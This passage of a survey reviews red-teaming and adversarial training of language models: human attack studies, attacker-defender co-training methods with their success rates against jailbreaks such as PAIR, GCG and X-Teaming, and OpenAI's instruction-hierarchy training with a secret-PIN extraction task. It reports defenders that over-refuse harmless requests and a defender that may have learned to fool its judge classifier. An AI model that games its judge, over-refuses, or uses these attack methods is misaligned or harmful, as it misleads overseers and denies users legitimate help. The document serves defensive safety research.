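The reward model's score was a biased measure here, because reinforcement learning had trained one of the four model types specifically to raise it. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect those models to score well by design. The workers' ratings are also imperfect, since people differ in what they count as success. Still, a team with only the automatic score would have reported an improvement with model size that the attackers did not notice. This is probably the best argument in these studies for asking people to rate the results of training, even when the reward is automatic.

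The example conversations had made models much less toxic in the team's earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, but models given them did no better than plain ones against people who could choose their own approach. The version that chose among 16 responses was the hardest to attack by the workers' ratings, though the researchers thought it often resisted attacks by being evasive.

To train Sparrow, a dialogue model that gives evidence for its factual claims, DeepMind (2022) asked raters to consider one plainly worded rule at a time instead of judging harm in general. In the cinema example, an employee might decide whether an answer gives away the ending, and separately whether it insults the customer. DeepMind trained a reward model on these judgments to estimate whether a response breaks a given rule, and used the estimates in reinforcement learning.

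Participants who tried to trick the finished Sparrow model into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. This is the clearest drop in failures among the three studies of chat models, but it compares the finished model with its starting point, so it includes the effect of everything else in Sparrow's training.

### Who the judges were, and how often they agreed

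A few people did most of the work behind the large totals in these studies. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. Roughly 20 workers supplied a similar share of the data at one stage of Bai and colleagues' work, and 25 people supplied more than 95% of the labels for Ziegler and colleagues. A model that has become hard for these people to break may still be easy to break for someone with different habits or more knowledge.

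Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. None of the 38,961 attacks in that data tested the models' ability to write code, although the models' training data included some. Some workers, who were paid by the task, reused one template many times with small changes. The researchers also doubted whether workers could judge answers on subjects such as weapons or chemistry, where a dangerous-looking answer may be useless and only an expert would know.

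People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks. The kappa for agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The second increase suggests that attackers judge their own work by a somewhat different standard from outsiders. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

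A precise definition may help judges agree. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" to the workers' intuition, whereas Ziegler and colleagues defined an injury as something at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Their labelers disagreed on only 0.39% of ordinary examples, though most of these were easy because just 2.4% described an injury. Using the same definition, they disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks. Successful attacks tend to lie near the boundary of a rule, so a loop sends its human judges unusually difficult cases. In Ziegler's study, a more trusted auditor settled the disagreements, and a developer who trains on human verdicts would need a similar arrangement.

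### What the comparisons isolate

Each of the five studies reports an improvement, but they compared different things.

| Study | Versions compared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Filters trained on attacks or on ordinary offensive messages | Choice of examples, in equal numbers |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Filters trained with or without attacks | Choice of examples, in equal numbers |
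| Bai and colleagues, weekly updates | Chat models trained on early comparisons or on a mixture of early and late ones | Freshness of comparisons, in equal numbers (helpfulness only) |
| Ganguli and colleagues | A prompted model and one trained with reinforcement learning | The whole of the reinforcement learning, including its human data |
| DeepMind | The original dialogue model and Sparrow | The whole of Sparrow's further training |

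The three tests with equal amounts of data are the most informative because they rule out the explanation that any extra data would have helped as much. But in these tests the researchers varied which examples people judged, and never replaced the people with an automatic judge for either version.

Isolating the effect of human verdicts would require training two copies of the same model on the same attacks, one with people's verdicts and the other with an automatic judge's. New attackers would then target both copies without being told which was which. The methods for this last step existed in 2022, when Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned attackers to filters and timed them, but they lacked an automatic judge good enough to be worth comparing with people.

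The studies also do not show how long an improvement lasts. Repeated rounds made attacks harder for the kind of people who took part. To find out whether a defence works against later attacks, researchers would have to test it again once outsiders have had time to develop new methods.

### The move to AI feedback

Anthropic began to replace people's judgements of harm in the same year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness, but a language model guided by written principles provided the feedback on harmlessness. The researchers also trained models on human feedback for both qualities, so they could compare human and AI preferences as sources of reward. This comparison is closer to the missing experiment than anything in the five earlier studies, but it does not test whether people should review the outputs that an automatic judge has flagged.

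People had even less to judge in the more recent experiments of Tan and colleagues (2026) and Lee and colleagues (2026). They no longer produced the verdicts used in training, and only checked samples to see how accurate the automatic judges were.

The earlier researchers had described the main reason for this change. Ganguli and colleagues called manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow, and saw automation as a next step. Ziegler and colleagues thought a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release.

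Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacker, but failed because they lacked a suitable automatic judge. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write examples on which two filters, trained on somewhat different data, gave very different answers. At least one filter had to be wrong about each such example, but the mistake was often a false alarm rather than a miss. The attacks also became too similar. To reward an attacker model for real successes, they needed a judge more accurate than the filter under attack, and the only one they had was a person. Co-training experiments now use an automatic judge instead.

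## Experiments that train attacker and defender models together

In co-training, the attacker and defender learn in the same run, so the attacks adapt as the defender improves. Five experiments released between June 2025 and June 2026 used this method or a close variant, mostly on defenders with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All five used software to determine which attacks had succeeded.

### Two linked objectives

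Each round starts from a seed, a plainly worded request with a label, harmful or harmless. In the cinema example, one seed might ask for the ending of the thriller and another for its running time. The attacker rewrites the seed, the defender answers the new version, and the judge scores the result. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, write the aims of the two models in their method, AdvGame, as a pair of quantities that training tries to make as large as possible:

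Attacker: E[R_A(c, s, x, y) − β · log(ρ(x | c, s) / ρ₀(x | c, s))]

Defender: E[R_D(c, s, x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

Here, s is the seed, c its label, x the rewritten request and y the response. The attacker in training is ρ, the defender is π, and ρ₀ and π₀ are the models they started from. R_A and R_D are the attacker's and defender's rewards, and E is the average over the seeds and both models' outputs. The second term in each line is the drift penalty. Its average is the KL divergence, so each line has the same form as the standard objective for a single model.

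The two objectives are linked because each average depends on both models. If the defender learns to refuse one wording, the attacker earns less reward from it and moves to others, which the defender then has to handle.

The attacker's drift penalty keeps its requests close to ordinary language. This makes useful attacks easier to find, but it also means the defender isn't trained against unreadable strings of characters. Paulus and colleagues accept that limit because other filters can catch unreadable text.

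The attacker also has to preserve the meaning of the seed. Otherwise it could turn the question about the running time into a request for the ending, and collect a reward when the defender rightly refused. AdvGame's judge rules out such rewritings. *CHASE* instead calculates the reward by multiplying two scores, so an attack that scores zero on either earns nothing. One score measures whether the attack drew out a specific and convincing answer, and the other measures how fully the answer meets the original request.

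### Zero-sum games and their guarantee

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, starts from a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is always the negative of the defender's (R_A = −R_D). It uses this game because of a theorem about the defender's score. The theorem assumes that the judge gives harmful responses a negative score, refusals zero, and safe, helpful responses a positive score. It also assumes that the models reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Under these assumptions, the defender's average score is at least zero on every possible prompt.

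The defender can always get zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be negative. If its average score on some prompt were negative, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the models would not be in equilibrium.

An average score of zero or more still allows an occasional harmful response to a prompt that usually gets good ones. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, rule this out with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best possible response to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. At this equilibrium, the defender never gives a harmful response, because it could raise its score by refusing instead.

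Both teams acknowledge that training only approximates an equilibrium, so neither theorem describes a model that anyone has trained. The drift penalty also changes the best attainable defender. Lambert derives a formula in which the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a positive number, so a harmful response that was possible before training stays possible. The most serious limit is that both theorems define a harmful response as one that the judge scores negatively, so a defender at equilibrium could still produce any harmful response that the judge misses.

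Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, because the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. Nonsense fails their judge's criteria, under which the defender should deflect harmful requests by offering safe, related information and comply with harmless ones. Winning this way would be easy and would teach the defender little. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

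Self-RedTeam and MAGIC also reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so a defender that refuses everything would lose the half of the game that uses harmless requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method developed at Microsoft that tests the defender less hard on harmless requests. Its attacker rewrites only harmful requests, and the harmless ones come unaltered from a dataset.

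### One model or two

Self-RedTeam trains one model to play both roles under different instructions, so training doesn't require memory for a second model. Training the two roles pushes the same parameters in opposite directions, so the training program compares each attack only with other attacks and each defence only with other defences.

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing parameters between attacker and defender because a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, since the right prompt could bring that ability out. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing updates interfere with each other. Neither team isolated the effect of sharing parameters. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that differs mainly in having two models and a reward that is not zero-sum. With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, attacks on HarmBench succeeded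 14.9% of the time against the AdvGame version and 16.8% against Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, another public collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the rates were 22.3% and 41.1%. Either the separate models or the different reward could account for AdvGame's lower rates.

Many chat models refuse to write attacks, which makes it harder to find a capable attacker for two-model training. Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that removing refusals does not by itself produce a good attacker. Against GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama modified in this way succeeded on 14.0% of HarmBench requests with a single message, compared with 69.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained as an attacker.

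### How GRPO turns scores into updates

MAGIC, AdvGRPO and CHASE all use GRPO. In full, the method divides each response's distance from its group's average by the standard deviation of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ, its advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

Suppose the cinema's assistant answers one reworded question four times, and the judge scores the answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, and it gives twice as much weight to the first as to the second.

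If the judge had given the same four answers 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the advantages would have been identical. The division lets the model learn from small differences, but small errors by the judge can then cause updates as large as those caused by real differences in quality.

A second rule limits the size of each change. The program may reuse one batch of answers for several updates, and for each token it tracks the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the batch stops moving that token's probability further in the same direction. The probability of a token in the best answer could therefore rise from 10% to about 12% before the program needs fresh answers. The attacker learns the same way, from several rewritings of one seed instead of several answers.

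GRPO provides no training signal when all the responses in a group get the same score, and this nearly stalled training in *CHASE*. Before training, its defender refused almost all plainly worded harmful requests and answered almost all of the attacks that the researchers had collected, so scores varied little within most groups. GRPO alone raised the refusal rate on those attacks from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled many more responses and trained the model to imitate the best refusals, adding an equal number of harmless examples to balance the attacks.

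In AdvGame's main version, the judge picks the better of two responses instead of giving numerical scores. A form of Direct Preference Optimization then raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the other. Paulus and colleagues chose this approach because language models compare two responses more reliably than they score one. Self-RedTeam uses scores but compares each one with those of a whole batch from the same role, whereas GRPO compares the scores of responses to a single prompt.

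### The five experiments on fixed tests

| Method | First released | How attacker and defender train | Defenders | Judge that supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | June 2025 | One model in both roles | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B), Llama-3.1-8B (two versions) | WildGuard, a classifier |
| AdvGame | December 2025 | Two models, updated together | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B, comparing pairs |
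| MAGIC | February 2026 | Two models, updated in turn | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B), Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3Guard, a classifier |
| AdvGRPO | June 2026 | Two models, updated in turn | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| CHASE | June 2026 | Two models, in up to three long cycles | Llama-3.1-8B | The StrongREJECT evaluator and a separate judge model |

Four of the teams trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on some of the same prompt sets. The next table gives the percentages before and after training. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that people shared online, and XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

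| Method | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 5.2 → 4.0 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 0.0 → 5.6 | 17.6 → 18.8 |
| MAGIC | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 0.8 → 3.2 | 6.0 → 5.5 |
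| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 0.8 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 11.2 | 4.4 → 6.4 |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the teams used different judges and test settings. All the rows start from the same untrained model, yet the attack success rate against it on HarmBench ranges from 18.8% to 36.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues present it as an advantage of AdvGRPO that its defenders comply with more of the harmless XSTest requests than AdvGame's, 95.6% for the better one against 81.2%, but they copied AdvGame's results from its paper. The untrained model complied with 95.6% in their own tests and 82.4% in AdvGame's, so neither method changed compliance much.

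Within each row, attack success falls on every test, often steeply. Refusal rates barely change on XSTest but rise on the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which imitate the form of jailbreaks. The size of the increase also depends on the model. AdvGame's Llama defender refused 30.1% of those requests, up from 1.2% before training, and 42.0% of the DAN attacks still succeeded against it.

Training hardly changed the defenders' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the Qwen2.5-7B defenders in AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all scored within 0.2 percentage points of the original model. The quality of open-ended answers declined more. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. MAGIC's score with the 14B Qwen model fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, and Self-RedTeam's with Llama fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

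The table omits the results of *CHASE* because the paper reports a different measure, the StrongREJECT score. This score is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises, up to 1, with how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. Over five attack methods not used in training, the defender's average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one cycle, and to 0.115 after three.

After the first cycle, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it complied with only 44.4% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. It complied with just 8% of harmless requests set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. *CHASE* gives no over-refusal rate for the second and third cycles, when the defender became even stricter.

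*CHASE* also shows that a plain attack success rate can misleadingly suggest that a defence is getting worse. Over the three cycles, the share of the attacker's attempts that got past a refusal rose from 51% to 76%, but their average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the answers became vaguer and less convincing.

### How much an adapting attacker adds

To isolate the effect of co-training, researchers have to compare it with otherwise similar training against attacks that do not adapt.

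*Chasing Moving Targets* compares training on fixed attacks with self-play, using the 14B Qwen model. Both versions were also trained to imitate ordinary helpful responses. On WildJailbreak, 50.5% of attacks succeeded against the version trained on fixed attacks and 37.2% against the self-play version. The difference was smaller on HarmBench (8.4% and 6.4%), and the rates were about the same on DAN (10.4% and 10.6%). Self-play without the imitation step lowered the WildJailbreak rate further, to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 36.9% before training to 21.0%. With the imitation step, the score was 38.1%.

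In AdvGame, freezing the attacker raised attack success from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN, and made almost no difference on HarmBench. Two less prominent choices had larger effects. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time, and 49.5% when the program sampled from the newest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions. The run with single scores appeared to be going better than the main run when measured by its own judge's scores, and its weaker defender was apparent only in the separate tests.

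Freezing the attacker had the opposite effect in MAGIC. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7% of the time against the defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% of the time against the one trained with a learning attacker. However, the first defender also refused 18.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, while the second refused 5.5%. Wen and colleagues fairly describe the full method, in which the attacker learns, as better balanced, but their result does not show that a learning attacker makes a defender harder to jailbreak.

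Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the attacker's size. The defender trained against the 14B attacker did better on every attack test than the one trained against the 7B attacker, with the largest gap on WildJailbreak (21.2% versus 31.7%). They conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. However, the defender trained against the 14B attacker also refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 4.4% for the other, so some of its apparent robustness may come from refusing more requests of any kind.

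They then removed one component of AdvGRPO at a time and trained each version three times:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added together before comparison | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Models swap turns at every step, not every ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Attacker starts without prior training | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

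The figures are average attack success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across the three runs. The second row concerns how the method combines several rewards, such as one for drawing out harm and one for writing a coherent prompt. The full method compares responses on each reward separately and then adds the results, so a reward with little variation still counts.

Every removal raised the averages, but the two large differences on WildJailbreak are only about as big as their standard errors, so chance could easily explain them. The clearest effect is on HarmBench, where removing the attacker's prior training made a difference of about twice its standard error. A plausible reason is that resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so if both models start untrained, the defender soon wins nearly every round and has little left to learn from.

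An attacker can also stop being useful by repeating itself. AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a narrow range of approaches, which may explain why about a quarter of the DAN attacks still worked. Two published remedies kept the attackers' wording more varied but did little to restore variety of approach. Self-RedTeam produced more varied approaches through self-play, where no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks.

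The source of the training attacks mattered in *CHASE* even without any adaptation. The team trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks from PAIR, an existing program that revises its prompts after each reply. This defender's StrongREJECT score against PAIR fell by 87% and 72% on the two test sets. Over all five attack methods, however, the average reduction was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defender trained on the learned attacks. A defence that does very well against the attack it was trained on can therefore be mediocre against others.

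### Whether anyone checked the judges

People had almost no part in these experiments. The main texts of the Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO papers don't mention a person checking the judge's verdicts or the trained defender's responses. Three of the researchers behind *CHASE* rated 100 pairs, but only to check the judge that measures how fully an answer meets the original request. Agreement between any two of them was moderate to substantial (kappas of 0.47 to 0.70). Language models scored all the final tests.

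Self-RedTeam provides some evidence, without relying on human review, that its defenders' gains are real. The defenders still improved when they were trained with one classifier and tested with another, and when other judges scored the attacks. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from one classifier's quirks, but these checks would miss errors that several judges share.

The results for MAGIC are less reassuring. Qwen3Guard supplied its training reward and also scored most of its tests. On plainly worded HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of responses harmful before training and 1.9% after. In a separate test with unaltered HarmBench requests, GPT-4o rated 25.6% harmful before training and 13.4% after. The two judges thus gave similar rates for the untrained model but rates that differed sevenfold for the trained one. This gap would be expected if the defender had partly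 learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard rates as safe, even when they are harmful. But Self-RedTeam's defender, which was trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% rated harmful by Qwen3Guard and 19.4% by GPT-4o. The two judges may also differ in how they rate the kind of cautious answer that safety training produces. A person could have settled the question by reading a few dozen of the disputed responses.

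None of the five methods updates its judge as the defender changes. Tan and colleagues do update theirs in TriPlay-RL, and Liang and colleagues repair the reward model alongside the defender in ARES.

### Results against adaptive attacks

The main objection to all the fixed-test results is that they overstate robustness, as Nasr and colleagues found for most of the published defences they attacked. *CHASE* tested its trained defender on prompts that PAIR had already produced, taken from a public benchmark, and none succeeded. When the team ran PAIR itself against the same defender, using requests from the same benchmark, the defender refused only 11% of the time, the same rate as before training. The two tests used different judges, and the answers did become somewhat less harmful, with the StrongREJECT score falling from 0.705 to 0.565. Even so, the first test greatly overstated the defender's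 robustness to PAIR. After three cycles, the defender refused 45% of the time.

The defenders trained in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC were also tested against attacks that adapted to them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise each attempt, AutoDAN and GCG search for prompts by automatic optimization, and X-Teaming plans attacks over several turns of conversation.

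| Method | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | GCG | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.5 → 18.5 | – | 55.5 → 33.6 | – | 88.0 → 80.0 |
| AdvGame | 45.0 → 7.2 | 48.8 → 10.0 | – | 61.6 → 25.3 | – |
| MAGIC | 44.4 → 25.3 | 63.8 → 35.6 | 47.8 → 24.4 | 43.9 → 11.3 | 94.9 → 85.4 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested AdvGRPO's defenders only on fixed collections of prompts, so the best evidence about attacker size does not cover attackers that adapt. They trained attackers to hold conversations of up to five turns, but they trained the defenders they report only on single messages.

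Co-training clearly helped against most of these attacks. AdvGame had the strongest results, especially against PAIR and TAP, which write prompts in ordinary language, as the attacker it trained with did. It did less well against GCG, whose prompts are usually unreadable. In the same tests, GCG succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam's defender (23.4%) than against AdvGame's.

Attacks over several turns remained very effective. The 85.4% for MAGIC is the share of requests for which at least one of ten approaches worked. The success rate of individual attempts was lower, and fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. The 85.4% figure is more relevant because a real attacker can also try ten approaches.

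A co-training method can work well on one recent model and fail on another. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to three recent models and attacked them with X-Teaming. The attack success rate fell from 80.5% to 17.0% on Qwen3.6-27B, from 100% to 78.6% on Ministral-3-14B, and only from 98.7% to 97.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *ReSI* and MAGIC share two authors, so this is not a fully independent test.

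Zheng and colleagues' own method is broader. Three attack programs, including MAGIC, look for weaknesses, and an automated research agent tries several ways of training the model on the successful attacks. The method repeats this process, accepting a new version only if it is safer and has not lost much helpfulness or ability to follow instructions. X-Teaming, an attack not used in training, succeeded on 17.0% to 43.4% of requests across four models trained this way. It succeeded on 56.7% to 84.9% against four leading models from other developers, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5. Because the method combines several kinds of training, these results cannot show how much co-training contributed.

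All these attacks are also weaker than the ones Nasr and colleagues used. They are general-purpose programs that adapt to the defender's replies but use no information about how it was trained. Paulus and colleagues ran theirs with default settings. Nobody in the five experiments tuned an attack to a particular defence, and none of the main results comes from people attacking the trained defender. OpenAI did have people attack a model it had trained on its IH-Challenge tasks. The figures in the table are better read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

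### Training a guard or a rewriter instead

Reinforcement learning can also train a separate model that protects the defender, as in Sangfor's guardrail. RSafe, an earlier project with the same first author as *ReSI*, trains a guard model to reason about what a safety policy requires before deciding whether a text violates it. Developers can use such a guard with a chat model whose parameters they can't access.

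*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) trains a small model that rewrites each request before the chat model sees it. The reward is high when the chat model refuses a rewritten jailbreak and when it answers a rewritten harmless request well. The rewriter also keeps learning after deployment. Whenever the chat model refuses a request, the program treats that request as harmful and trains the rewriter to make the refusal more certain. An attacker's small variations on a refused prompt should then be less likely to get through.

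In one test, AutoDAN's attacks succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 40% with a rewriter that had stopped learning, and 23% with one that kept learning. AutoDAN revised its prompts during the test, so this is better evidence than a test with a fixed list of prompts, though again nobody designed an attack specifically to beat the rewriter.

The program treats every refusal as correct, so if the cinema's assistant wrongly refuses to give the running time, the program will train the rewriter to cause the same refusal next time. Kaneko and colleagues limit the damage by penalizing drift and mixing in earlier harmless examples, but no person checks whether a refusal was right before the rewriter learns from it.

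## OpenAI's experiment with code-checked rewards and human attackers

People had almost no part in the co-training experiments, but in March 2026 OpenAI published an experiment that involved them before and after training. Its researchers built IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks in which a short program can check whether an attack has worked. People reviewed those programs before training began. During training, software wrote the attacks and supplied the rewards. Then 127 hired red-teamers attacked the trained model.

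### The instruction hierarchy

"IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, an order of trust among the sources of a model's instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) because models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's rules. OpenAI now ranks four sources, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user and tool. For the cinema's assistant, the system message might contain OpenAI's safety policies, and the developer message might contain the chain's ban on spoilers. The user is the customer, and a tool might return the text of a web page.

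A model should still follow a less trusted source when its instructions don't conflict with those of a more trusted one. The assistant should answer in Spanish if the customer asks it to, but the chain's rule prevails if the customer asks for the ending. Some rules, however, are only defaults that users can override. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted in its explanation of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The model should generally comply, although a default rule discourages abuse.

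Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of such conflicts and deliberately left out jailbreaks, to see whether the training would carry over to them. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work.

### Replacing the judge with a program

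OpenAI describes three problems with using reinforcement learning to teach the hierarchy. A model may break a rule because the rule is too complicated, even if it understands whose instruction takes priority. A judge model may give the wrong verdict. The defender may also learn to refuse everything. The tasks in IH-Challenge therefore have simple rules that a Python script can check, and they include harmless requests that the model must answer.

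The researchers give an example of a judge model's mistake. The system message told the defender to classify the mood of a text as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and a less trusted message asked for the answer to start with a capital letter. The defender correctly answered "positive", in lower case, but the judge marked the attack as successful. Training on that verdict would have penalized the right answer. A script that compares the answer with the three permitted words would have marked it correctly.

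Scripts also reduce human review, because a person can check a script once and then use it to score any number of responses, rather than judging each flagged output separately. For IH-Challenge, the grading scripts had to pass unit tests, which are small trials with known correct results, and then a final manual review.

The dataset has four kinds of task. The first kind sets a single rule, and the second sets several, any of which the attacker can try to break. In the third, the correct output depends on the user's message, such as when the model has to sort texts into categories by looking for certain words. The fourth tests for over-refusal.

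### One task from start to finish

In one task, the system message gives the defender a secret four-digit PIN and forbids it to reveal the number. The attacker, another language model, receives a description of the rule and writes a user message to extract the PIN. It can test the message on the defender and revise it based on the result until it uses up a fixed budget. A script then searches the defender's reply for the four digits. The defender receives the reward if they are absent, and reinforcement learning makes such replies more likely.

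Unlike in co-training, where the attacker also learns, the attacker's parameters here stay fixed. It can still adapt its messages to the defender by testing and revising them.

A defender could do well on this task by refusing to discuss PINs at all. A companion task therefore keeps the same system message but starts from a harmless request for a made-up PIN to use in testing. The attacker rewrites this request so that it looks forbidden but still means the same thing. To check the meaning, the rewritten request also goes to a second model that follows every instruction. The attacker does best when this model answers correctly and the defender needlessly refuses, so the defender has to learn to answer harmless requests even when they look forbidden.

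The script in the PIN task counts only the exact digits. If the defender spelled them out as words, it would reveal the secret and still earn the reward. The cinema task has the same weakness because its script searches for the murderer's name. The researchers accepted this narrow definition and told the attacker that variations would not count. The definition makes the verdict unambiguous, but it also makes the task easier than keeping a secret in real life.

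### Results on fixed tests

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks to produce an internal model called GPT-5 Mini-R. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The benchmarks covered the training tasks, unfamiliar tasks and attacks that people had written earlier. OpenAI also published separate scores, on which higher is better:

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
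|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, a game of guarding a password: user against developer | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Internal conversations: user against developer | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Internal conversations: developer against system | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Harmless requests in IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests in TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
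| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

OpenAI lists the last two results under the heading "No capability regressions", although both fell. The losses are small compared with the gain in robustness, but most conversations involve no attack, so ordinary users might notice the losses more than the gain.

The model also became better at resisting prompt injections. Its score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00 on OpenAI's internal test, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the perfect score gives little information about how well the model resists new ones.

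When the researchers trained without the over-refusal tasks, robustness rose slightly further, to 95.7%, but the average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. In conversations on sensitive subjects, the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### From secret PINs to unsafe requests

The researchers left jailbreak tasks that seek harmful content out of training because no program can grade the answers objectively. A script can find a four-digit PIN in an answer, but it cannot reliably tell whether a paragraph about chemicals is dangerous. Training on simple conflicts over PINs, banned words and output formats still reduced the rate of unsafe behavior on general safety tests from 6.6% to 0.7%, without a loss of helpfulness.

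The main safety tests put a written safety policy in the system prompt, so an unsafe request from a user conflicted with a more trusted instruction. The trained model was safer than the original even when both had the same policy, so the policy text alone does not explain the improvement. But the hierarchy can help only if some trusted instruction covers the request. For example, if the cinema chain's instructions did not mention spoilers, a model that ranked its instructions perfectly could still give away the ending.

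The tests, which OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, consist of conversations with several turns. Language models grade the responses, according to OpenAI's material on GPT-5. Although a program supplied the reward during training, the evidence of transfer to unsafe requests therefore depends on the kind of judge that the researchers had considered too fallible for training. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic, as it warns in its report on GPT-5.5 Instant.

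Academic researchers have found similar transfer in smaller models. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,192 tasks with rules such as those on format, length and keywords. In half the tasks, the user's request conflicted with the rule. Scripts supplied the rewards, and none of the tasks concerned safety. With the same safety instructions in the prompt, WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 64.05% of the time before training and 41.25% after. Compliance with harmless requests fell only from 99.2% to 97.6%.

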